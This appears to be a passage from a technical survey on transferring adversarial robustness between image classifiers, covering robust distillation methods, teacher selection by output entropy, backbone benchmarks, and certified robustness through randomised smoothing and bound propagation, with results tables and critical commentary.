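A company that runs its classifier on many kinds of phone and chip may need a different network size for each. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) train all the sizes together in *ProARD*. They build one large network whose layers can shrink, and the smaller students share its weights. Each of the network's five stages can have two, three or four layers, and each layer has three possible widths and three possible expansions (the number of channels in its middle part). That makes

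$$(9^2+9^3+9^4)^5\approx 2\times10^{19}$$

possible students.

ProARD first trains the largest network alone with TRADES for 300 epochs, then uses it as the teacher. Training every student is impossible, so each update samples only a few and distils the teacher into them with RSLAD. Sampling from all sizes at the start left the most accurate student about 13 points less accurate on clean images than a separately trained ResNet50. ProARD instead varies only the width for 120 epochs, then width and depth for another 120, and finally all three dimensions.

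To pick a student for a given device, Mousavi and colleagues measure the clean and robust accuracy of 2,000 students and train a small network to predict both from a student's dimensions. The predictions are typically off by less than one percentage point. An evolutionary search then uses them to find the best student within a limit on computation.

On CIFAR-10, the chosen ResNet-style student reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 54.2% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 86.0% and 52.6% for a ResNet50 trained separately with RSLAD. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.8 points more accurate on clean images but 0.6 points less robust. Sharing weights therefore seems to do little harm to accuracy or robustness, though these results don't include AutoAttack and the chosen student has slightly more parameters than the ResNet50.

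Mousavi and colleagues report that ProARD used 60 times less computation than training separate RSLAD students for 50 devices. The entire ProARD run would then have used less computation than training a single student, which is hard to reconcile with its 660 epochs of training. If each separate student took 300 epochs, with similar computation per epoch, ProARD would use about 23 times less computation for 50 devices and would use less for any number of devices above two.

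## Comparisons across many published robust models

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust networks from many research groups by their accuracy under AutoAttack and offers their weights for download. Anyone can therefore compare different teachers while keeping the distillation method and the student fixed. Such comparisons help explain why a very robust teacher can produce a weak student.

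### Robust saturation

Zi, Zhao and colleagues introduced RSLAD in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) and used it to distil each of six teachers into a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The teachers were ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and three wide residual networks (WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16). The student's AutoAttack accuracy rose with teacher size up to WRN-34-10 and then fell. They call this robust saturation and suggest that the largest teachers are too complex for a small student to imitate.

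With teachers smaller than WRN-34-10, the student could become more robust than its teacher, especially when both were ResNet18s. Zi and colleagues conclude that one round of adversarial training leaves a network less robust than it could be, and that a second round with the first network as teacher can recover part of the missing robustness.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teacher size, though. Zi and colleagues trained the four smaller teachers themselves with TRADES but took the two largest from another research group, and the student's robustness starts to fall exactly where the teachers' training changes.

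Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the content of the soft labels matters. The researchers trained the ResNet18 with RSLAD on labels from three sources and measured its AutoAttack accuracy.

| Source of the soft labels | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Robust WRN-34-10 | 51.49% | 51.32% |
| Label smoothing | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinary WRN-34-10 | 42.87% | 42.08% |

Label smoothing moves a fixed amount of probability from the true class to the others, regardless of the image. It still worked better than labels from an ordinary network, which put more probability on the true class. Overconfident labels may therefore be harmful even when they are correct.

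### Fifteen teachers for one student

Lee and Chung tested many more teachers in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, which came out before their *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They distilled 15 RobustBench networks into a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using six methods for each teacher: ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD, IGDM and a variant called AKD. The table shows eight of the teachers. All accuracies are under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the last column shows how well attacks transfer from student to teacher.

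| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Teacher | Student, RSLAD | Student, average of six methods | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 43.17% | 0.20 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 70.69% | 47.38% | 46.40% | 0.37 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 67.73% | 49.07% | 48.10% | 0.54 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 50.20% | 0.68 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 42.05% | 0.15 |
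| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 59.53% | 49.56% | 48.50% | 0.65 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 51.87% | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | 11 | 55.54% | 45.33% | 45.37% | 0.37 |

The same student reached 46.46% with TRADES and no teacher. The most robust teacher, at 73.71%, produced a student two points below that baseline, while a teacher at 56.94% produced one almost six points above it.

Size alone cannot explain these results. The three WRN-28-10 teachers in the table have the same number of parameters, yet their students' averages range from 42.05% to 48.50%. The ResNet18 teacher has the same architecture and size as its students, yet they still did worse on average than TRADES. Across all 15 teachers, the students' average accuracy has a correlation of 0.06 with the teacher's number of parameters and −0.33 with the teacher's robust accuracy.

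The students of ineffective teachers showed severe robust overfitting. When trained with RSLAD, the student of the 73.71% teacher lost 5.44 points of accuracy under PGD-20 between its best epoch and its last, and the student of the 63.38% teacher lost 7.01 points. The students of the 64.20% and 56.94% teachers lost no more than 0.20 points.

### Attacks on the student that also move the teacher

Lee and Chung explain the difference by how the teacher responds to pictures crafted to fool the student. Let $\delta_S$ be an attack computed on the student and $\delta_T$ one computed on the teacher. A training picture x counts as a transferable adversarial sample if

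$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

A training picture passes the test if the attack on the student brings the teacher's output closer to what a direct attack on the teacher would produce than to the teacher's output for the clean picture. The transferable share is the fraction of training pictures that pass.

Suppose a teacher in a two-class task gives the true class a probability of 99% on the clean picture and 60% when attacked directly. If the student's attack lowers the probability to 70%, the teacher's output diverges by 0.78 from its clean output and by 0.02 from its directly attacked output, so the picture counts as transferable. If the attack lowers it only to 98%, the divergences are 0.004 and 0.42, and the picture doesn't count. An attack can therefore count as transferable even when the teacher still classifies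 the picture correctly. The 73.71% and 63.38% teachers correctly classified about 99% of the training pictures attacked through the student.

Across the 15 teachers, the correlation between the transferable share and the students' average accuracy is about 0.94. A plausible reason is that a teacher barely affected by the attack assigns almost all its probability to one class. Its labels are then nearly the same as ordinary hard labels, so distillation becomes similar to plain adversarial training, which tends to overfit.

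To test the role of confidence more directly, Lee and Chung kept one teacher, the WRN-70-16 at 64.20%, and mixed increasing amounts of the true label into its outputs. They trained students on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and compared their predictions on attacked test images. The more true label they added, the more the students disagreed, and robust overfitting grew with this disagreement. This is stronger evidence than comparing different teachers, because only the labels changed.

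In another experiment with the 73.71% teacher, the student trained on all the data for 90 epochs and then continued on only part of it. Continuing on the 4,839 transferable pictures gave 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.42% for all 50,000 pictures and 43.05% for the other 45,161. In the later part of training, a tenth of the data therefore gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole set, though the differences among all three results are small.

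The transferable share depends on the student as well as the teacher, which weakens it as an explanation. With the same teacher, a different training method raised it from 0.199 to 0.326. Stronger attacks during training also raised it for another teacher. A high share may therefore partly result from successful distillation. The share is also awkward for choosing a teacher, because it can only be measured after training a student.

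### Reweighting the training pictures

SAAD, the method that Lee and Chung propose, gives more weight to pictures on which the teacher is uncertain. Measuring transferability exactly would require an extra attack on the teacher for every picture, so SAAD uses the entropy of the teacher's output on the picture attacked through the student:

$$w=H\big(T(x+\delta_S)\big)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the teacher's probability for class c. Entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one class and reaches 2.30 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. If the teacher gives 70% to one class and 30% to another, the picture gets a weight of 0.61. If it gives 99.9% to one class and spreads the rest evenly, the picture gets a weight of 0.01 and counts about a sixtieth as much. Entropy is an imperfect substitute, since a randomly chosen transferable picture has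 higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one only about 77% of the time.

The distillation loss itself combines AdaAD and IGDM. The table compares SAAD with that combination, without the weights, for a ResNet18 student under AutoAttack.

| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | AdaAD with IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| 63.38% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| 57.71% | 52.55% | 52.69% |

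SAAD helps greatly with the two ineffective teachers and makes almost no difference with the effective one. Part of the improvement comes from averaging the student's weights over the later epochs of training. When Lee and Chung added this averaging to AdaAD with IGDM, its result with the 63.38% teacher rose from 44.76% to 48.18%. Averaging therefore accounts for 3.4 points of the gain, leaving about 2.2 for the rest of the method.

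Changing the teacher helps even more. Plain RSLAD with the 56.94% teacher gave 52.21%, more than SAAD reached with the most robust teacher available. SAAD is most useful when the teacher can't be changed. On CIFAR-100, for example, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.81% to 27.58% with a WRN-70-16 teacher that worked poorly with other methods.

The weighting can also lower clean accuracy, because pictures on which the teacher is certain have almost no effect on training. A variant uses clean versions of those pictures for ordinary distillation. With the 63.38% teacher, this raised the student's clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 50.35% to 49.72%.

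### Pictures that a small network cannot learn robustly

The transferable share shows which teachers fail, but it doesn't explain why their confidence hurts the student. In their later paper, Lee and Chung trace the problem to particular training images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: PGD adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. They used each network's checkpoint from the epoch with the best robust test accuracy and attacked all 50,000 training images with ten steps of PGD.

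A picture is robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

| Architecture | Unlearnable pictures | Learnable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Bad labels can't account for most of these pictures, since MobileNetV2 fails on 18% of the training set and WRN-34-10 on only 3%. The number of such pictures for ResNet18 also changes with the perturbation budget, falling to 38 at 2/255 and rising to 7,865 at 10/255. Whether a picture is learnable depends on the architecture and the budget as well as on the picture.

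These pictures are "unlearnable" only at the best epoch. If adversarial training continues, a ResNet18 eventually fits nearly all of them, even under attack. To test whether it learns anything useful from them, Lee and Chung randomly shuffled the pictures' labels. Robust test accuracy followed almost the same course as with the correct labels, so the network had apparently just memorised the pictures. By contrast, shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable pictures made the network much less robust on test data.

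Lee and Chung propose that a large teacher can be confident on a picture because it has learned robust features that a small student cannot represent. To match that confidence, the student has to memorise accidental details of the picture, which an attacker can later exploit. The student does not have to do this to match an uncertain teacher. Lee and Chung also prove a version of this for a simplified network. Size therefore still matters, since smaller students have more unlearnable pictures, but a large teacher does harm only if it is confident on them. A similar limit may explain why simple networks failed to copy a ResNet50 with Robust Representation Matching.

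The damage from this overfitting mostly doesn't show up on clean pictures. Between its best epoch and its last, an adversarially trained ResNet18 lost its robustness on about 10% of the test pictures, but it still classified over 95% of those pictures correctly when they were unaltered.

### A rule for choosing a teacher

Lee and Chung turn this account into a selection rule. An engineer trains one network of the student's architecture with ordinary adversarial training and keeps the version from its best epoch. The training images that this network misclassifies under attack stand in for the unlearnable set, so there is no need to train 60 networks. The engineer then runs each candidate teacher on attacked versions of those images and picks the one whose outputs have the highest average entropy. The rule requires one adversarial training run and no distillation.

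Across 19 public CIFAR-10 teachers, entropy on these images had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The result was similar when the reference network was trained with TRADES. The teachers' own clean and robust accuracy predicted the student's robust accuracy poorly.

The researchers also compared two teachers under five distillation methods. The low-entropy teacher is a WRN-70-16 with 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy and an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable pictures, about what results when a network assigns 99% probability to one class. The high-entropy teacher is a WRN-34-20 with 57.71% AutoAttack accuracy and an average entropy of 1.882, about what results from an even split among six or seven classes. The table gives the ResNet18 student's AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training.

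| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

The less robust teacher was better by 8 to 12 points with every method. With the high-entropy teacher, the best and worst methods were only four points apart, so the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method.

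Stopping training early would reduce the gap. Under PGD-20, students of the low-entropy teacher lost an average of 7.23 points between their best epoch and their last, while students of the high-entropy teacher lost 0.53. The gap was 12.5 points at the end but would have been about 5.8 points if each student had stopped at its best epoch, so late overfitting explains a little over half of it.

Correlations across public models alone can't show that confidence causes the failures. The teachers also differ in architecture, training data and training method, and in the earlier comparison of 15 teachers, the two whose students did best on average were trained with the same method. Lee and Chung therefore add several experiments that change one part of the set-up.

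The most informative experiment replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, and the effect on distillation depended on the teacher. Robustness fell as the share of unlearnable images grew, both with plain adversarial training and with distillation from the confident 63.38% teacher. With the uncertain 56.94% teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and the student never fitted all its training images under attack.

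Another experiment used checkpoints from the best and last epochs of a single ResNet18 training run as teachers, distilling each into a new ResNet18. The earlier teacher reduced robust overfitting and the later one made it worse. Differences in size and architecture can't explain this result, but the later teacher's lower robustness on test images might.

Varying the perturbation budget gave a similar result. At 8/255, students of four teachers had between 41.85% and 55.47% robust accuracy, ranked in the same order as their teachers' entropy. At 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable, the students all had between 79.46% and 81.42%. A smaller budget also makes robust training easier in other ways, so this result alone is weaker evidence.

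These experiments are good evidence that confident labels on hard pictures cause much of the overfitting. A more direct test would soften a confident teacher's outputs on only the unlearnable pictures. The evidence comes mainly from small pictures, and Lee and Chung do not explain why some robust networks become so much more confident than others.

### Choosing a backbone for a new task

Transferring robustness to a new task means choosing a pre-trained backbone. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 backbones, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small datasets: everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images of land use. The training sets had between about 1,000 and 7,000 images. Each backbone was adversarially fine-tuned with cross-entropy loss and, separately, with TRADES, both using ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

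The researchers combined each loss with full fine-tuning for either 5 or 50 epochs and with linear probing for 50 epochs, which made 1,440 training configurations. They tested each configuration on clean images, on images with common corruptions, and under AutoAttack in three norms (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1), giving 7,200 measurements.

The best configuration was a ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network. It was pre-trained with ordinary supervised learning on ImageNet-22k, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, then fully fine-tuned with TRADES for 50 epochs. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all datasets and types of test. The best results were about 41% for 5 epochs of full fine-tuning and about 43% for linear probing.

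Convolutional networks came first on every dataset. Hybrids, which combine convolution with a transformer's attention layers, took second and third place overall. They also did best among small networks, where a CoaT-Tiny with fewer than 10 million parameters averaged 53%. TRADES generally beat the cross-entropy loss, especially on large networks, but the two were about equal on transformers.

Adversarial pre-training helped most when fine-tuning was limited. Backbones pre-trained this way took the top three places in both 5-epoch fine-tuning and linear probing. But with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked only ninth out of 80 combinations of backbone and loss. Longer adversarial fine-tuning can apparently build enough robustness from good features learned in ordinary pre-training.

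This result seems to conflict with Hua and colleagues' finding that robust pre-training added 14 points on Caltech-256 even with full fine-tuning. But they compared robust and ordinary pre-training on the same architecture. The benchmark includes only five robust backbones, all pre-trained on the standard thousand-class ImageNet, while the top-ranked backbone was pre-trained on a larger dataset. The ranking is therefore better evidence of which public backbone to pick than of what robust pre-training would achieve with the same data.

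The results for CLIP-style pre-training on images and captions also depend on the architecture. Hua and colleagues found it a poor starting point for a vision transformer. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a ConvNeXt-Base pre-trained this way ranked fourth overall.

The benchmark's advice to change the loss between pre-training and fine-tuning rests on weaker evidence. Among the robust backbones, the best configuration used a different loss for fine-tuning on five of the six datasets. But all five backbones were pre-trained with the cross-entropy loss, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES, which generally did better anyway. If keeping and changing the loss were equally likely to win, changing it would win on at least five of six datasets about 11% of the time, although the paper reports a p-value of 0.041.

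For engineers who can't test every backbone in full, the researchers recommend linear probing with TRADES as a low-compute preview, because its ranking of backbones agreed best with the ranking from 50-epoch fine-tuning. It is less suitable for choosing between robust and ordinary backbones, since the robust ones that lead under linear probing lose that lead when all layers are trained for longer.

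## Certified and formally verified robustness after transfer

Almost every robust accuracy so far comes from an attack. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found no adversarial example. Certified robustness requires a proof that covers every change within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds such a proof. It can underestimate robustness but never overestimate it:

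$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

A network's certified accuracy can be far lower than its accuracy under attack. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network that kept 73.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 2/255 in ℓ∞. A verifier given up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The network may be about as robust as AutoAttack suggests, but the verifier couldn't prove it in the time allowed.

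### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a vote among a network's answers instead of the network itself. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, lets the network f classify each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

A small adversarial change barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Suppose the top class gets a share $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an ℓ2 length below

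$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. At σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.32, and a vote of 99% to 1% gives 0.58.

The proof uses the worst network that could have produced the vote, one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. A change of length 0.25 moves the cloud one standard deviation towards that boundary and lowers the top class's share of the vote from 90% to 61%. At length 0.32, the share falls to 50%. Since such a network is possible, nobody can prove a radius larger than 0.32 from the votes alone.

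The proof assumes nothing about the network's design, so it works for large networks. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy, and 12% at a radius of 3. But users can only estimate the vote shares by sampling, so each certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

An ℓ2 certificate also guarantees little against the ℓ∞ budgets common elsewhere. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by ε gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 55ε, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ attacks only up to a budget of about 2.3/255.

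### Bound propagation

Bound propagation certifies the network itself. It starts from the interval that each input value can occupy within the ℓ∞ budget and computes, layer by layer, intervals that must contain every neuron's output. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), a layer with weights W and bias b turns intervals with centres μ and radii r into

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

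where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP applies it to both ends of each interval.

Take a picture x = (1, 0.5) and a network with two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad z=h_1-h_2$$

The network classifies the picture correctly when z = h₁ − h₂ is positive. On the clean picture, z = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If an attacker can change each input number by up to 0.2, h₁ lies between 1.1 and 1.9 and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.9. Then z is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, so the network is certified to classify the picture correctly under any such attack.

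At a budget of 0.3, h₁ lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and h₂ between 0 and 1.1. The lower bound on z is now −0.2, so IBP can't certify the picture, although no attack would succeed. The bound combines the lowest h₁, at (0.7, 0.2), with the highest h₂, at (1.3, 0.2), but no single picture produces both.

Branch and bound, the usual exact method, removes this error by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then z = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ < x₂, then z = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. z is positive in both cases, so the picture is robust. But each ReLU that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so verification time can grow exponentially with network size.

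### Certified Robustness Transfer

Smoothing works best with a network that gives consistent answers on noisy images, and training one is slow. SmoothMix, a leading method for this, takes about five times as long as ordinary training. The researchers behind Robust Representation Matching developed Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT) to avoid repeating this work for each new architecture. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, give the student and a certifiably robust teacher the same noisy training images and minimise the distance between their output probabilities:

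$$\big\|T(x+\eta)-S(x+\eta)\big\|_2$$

CRT needs no attack and no true labels. Its rationale follows from an identity for the average probability of the true class y:

$$\mathbb E_\eta[S_y(x+\eta)]=\mathbb E_\eta[T_y(x+\eta)]-\mathbb E_\eta[T_y(x+\eta)-S_y(x+\eta)]$$

If the teacher gives the true class an average probability of 90% on noisy copies of an image and the student falls 2 points short, the student still gives it 88%. A high average probability usually means a large share of the votes, and therefore a large radius. This helps explain why matching outputs works here when it often fails on clean images, because the certificate depends only on the student's outputs on noisy images, which it learned to copy from the teacher.

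The identity doesn't guarantee a close match on test images. But the researchers certify each student separately, so its certificates hold however well the transfer worked. (Shao and colleagues' conditional guarantee for gradient matching starts from the teacher's robustness instead.)

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The teacher for all the CRT students is the ResNet110 in the first row.

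| Network | Training | Clean | Certified, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | SmoothMix | 76.89% | 57.42% | 19.0 |
| ResNeXt29 | SmoothMix | 75.98% | 53.78% | 45.2 |
| ResNeXt29 | CRT | 77.57% | 58.31% | 4.8 |
| DLA | SmoothMix | 77.72% | 57.69% | 35.6 |
| DLA | CRT | 77.31% | 58.26% | 3.5 |
| RegNetX | SmoothMix | 76.48% | 56.36% | 15.4 |
| RegNetX | CRT | 77.89% | 59.36% | 3.4 |

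All three students have slightly higher certified accuracy than both their teacher and the directly trained version of the same network. Part of this lead comes from the training settings. With CRT's settings, SmoothMix brought DLA to 58.61%, just above the CRT student, but the other two networks remained two to three points below their CRT students. The researchers trained each network once, so differences of less than a point mean little.

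CRT was about eight times faster on average, reducing the total training time for the three networks from 96.2 to 11.7 hours. Including the 19 hours spent training the teacher, it was about three times faster. Someone without a teacher can train a small one first. Training a ResNet20 teacher and then a ResNet110 student took 10.1 hours, about half as long as training the ResNet110 directly. The student's average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero, was 0.540, compared with 0.550 for direct training.

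Robustness also persisted through repeated transfer. When each student taught the next, the average radius was 0.558 for ResNeXt29, 0.570 for DLA and 0.559 for RegNetX. Transfer from the convolutional ResNet110 to a vision transformer was less consistent. At σ = 0.25, the transformer's average radius was 0.415, the same as with direct training and well below the teacher's 0.550. At σ = 0.5, it reached 0.653, compared with 0.515 for direct training and 0.725 for the teacher.

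On ImageNet, the students matched their teachers but fell well short of direct training. A ResNet18 teacher with an average certified radius of 0.653 produced a ResNet50 student with 0.661, whereas training a ResNet50 directly with SmoothMix gave 0.799. A ResNet50 teacher produced a RegNetX student with 0.788, compared with 0.877 for direct training. Robust Representation Matching showed a similar shortfall in attack-based tests on Restricted-ImageNet when a simple teacher trained a more capable student. Vaishnavi and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, but the gaps of 10% to 17% between the students and networks trained directly with SmoothMix are large.

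The teacher also needs to be robust under the method used to certify the student. A ResNeXt trained with bound propagation had an average certified radius of only 0.064 under smoothing, and its student had 0.065.

### Combining a teacher with bounds

Bound propagation can be part of training as well as testing. The training loop computes the worst outputs that the intervals allow and lowers the loss on them, which keeps the intervals narrow but reduces clean accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, try to recover some of that accuracy with an adversarially trained teacher. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

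$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

where x′ is an image attacked through the student and $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the cross-entropy on the worst outputs. The first term is the loss of Adversarially Robust Distillation at temperature 1, without true labels. The weight α on the bounds was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

The closest method without a teacher is MTL-IBP, which uses the true label on attacked images instead of the teacher's soft labels. All networks in the table have the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. All budgets are in ℓ∞, and the MNIST budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1.

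| Dataset and budget | MTL-IBP, clean / certified | AD-CERT, clean / certified | Teacher, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18% / 98.37% | 99.25% / 98.53% | 99.47% / 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% / 93.90% | 98.85% / 93.98% | 99.43% / 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.21% / 65.08% | 88.67% / 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 73.55% / 41.99% |
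| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 40.06% / 28.19% | 46.78% / 33.16% |

The teachers had almost no certified accuracy. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier failed on all of the first ten images it tried for every teacher. The students' certified robustness therefore came from training with bounds. The CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 65.08% and an accuracy of 68.39% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

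AD-CERT's gains in certified accuracy are small. At 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% over three training runs and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05%, a gap smaller than MTL-IBP's reported spread of 0.90 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gain also depended on tuning. With one loss weight left at MTL-IBP's value, AD-CERT had 27.68% certified accuracy, no better than MTL-IBP, although its clean accuracy was still over five points higher.

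The teacher's robustness contributed little. At 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered certified accuracy only from 35.85% to 35.37%. The same change lowered accuracy by 5.61 points in Goldblum and colleagues' attack-based test. Soft labels may help with bounds whether or not the teacher is robust. With a true label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between logits grows, but with a soft label it is lowest at a finite gap. If the teacher gives two classes 90% and 5%, that gap is log(90/5), or about 2.9.

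De Palma's method, CC-Dist, matches features instead of outputs. For each student feature, it blends the value on an attacked image with the IBP bounds to get an interval, then penalises the distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of that interval. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. It also improved both accuracies on Tiny-ImageNet and on 64×64 ImageNet images. At a radius of 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by one point without a clear change in certified accuracy.

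Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist by 5.4 points in certified accuracy at 2/255. But they ran CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings and got 59.80%, well below De Palma's own result. AD-CERT's lead is about half a point if we compare each method's best published figures.

Another of their experiments, run without the bounds, supports the earlier doubts about copying clean outputs. At 8/255, a student that copied a robust teacher on clean images had 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. Training the student on attacked images raised its accuracy to 41.64%. Both networks had the same architecture and the temperature was 1 throughout, so differences in architecture or temperature don't explain the failure.

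Teacher and student share one small architecture in all the main AD-CERT and CC-Dist experiments, so these results don't show whether a teacher with a different architecture would help. Larger tests are difficult because verification is slow. Certifying the AD-CERT student on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about three days. These networks are also weaker at the larger budget of 8/255, where SortNet, a specialised design trained without a teacher, reached 40.39% certified accuracy, more than four points above AD-CERT.

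### Measuring local robustness on a new task

All the certified students above perform their teacher's task. A bachelor's thesis from Leiden University examines what happens when the task changes, using a measure from formal verification. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, proposed finding the largest perturbation budget at which the network stays robust on each image, rather than fixing one budget for all images, and studying the distribution of these values.

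*Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Wünsch, 2026) adopted the measure but replaced the verifier with a 40-step PGD attack, because exact verification would have taken 100 to 10,000 times as long. It therefore reports the smallest change at which the attack succeeded, which is an upper bound on the true value and does not guarantee robustness to smaller changes.

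Wünsch took adversarially trained networks and retrained their last layers on clean images, transferring four from MNIST digits to EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters for a total of 47 classes, and five from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that fools the network, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by accuracy on clean images. "Best transfer" is the version with the highest median.

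| Network and target | Ordinary training | Direct adversarial training | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest convolutional, EMNIST | 0.035 / 84.8% | 0.270 / 80.9% | 0.050 / 84.4% |
| Fully connected, EMNIST | 0.050 / 84.8% | 0.315 / 77.5% | 0.115 / 77.0% |
| Four-layer convolutional, EMNIST | 0.075 / 87.9% | 0.405 / 84.6% | 0.260 / 86.0% |
| Seven-layer convolutional, EMNIST | 0.070 / 87.4% | 0.415 / 85.9% | 0.270 / 86.7% |
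| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | 0.002 / 55.1% | 0.021 / 47.1% | 0.018 / 19.7% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.002 / 64.6% | 0.018 / 52.8% | 0.028 / 10.5% |

Wünsch concludes that about two thirds of the robustness transfers. That fits the two larger EMNIST networks well, but the smaller ones kept much less. The seven-layer network did best with five layers retrained, and retraining a sixth reduced its median from 0.270 to 0.070. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* found a similar sudden drop using PGD-20.

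The CIFAR-100 medians are misleading because they include only images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered. Half of the ResNet34's correct answers survived a change of 0.018, but these were only about 10% of all test images, compared with about 24% for the directly trained network under a slightly larger change. The WideResNet's apparent advantage over direct training is based on about a tenth of the test set.

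The EMNIST figures also show that the attack missed some adversarial examples. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so beyond that point only images of a single class could remain correctly classified. Yet the distributions extend to about 0.6.

Retraining on adversarial examples worked better on CIFAR-100. With its last two blocks retrained this way, the WideResNet had a median of 0.022 and 47.8% clean accuracy. Retraining took about a tenth as long as direct adversarial training, not counting the time to train the source network. Hendrycks and colleagues' much stronger results from ImageNet support the same conclusion. Robust overfitting may have lowered the median for direct training, because Wünsch had no time to tune the training settings and the direct run lasted 200 epochs, compared with 30 for retraining.

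## What theory proves about inherited robustness

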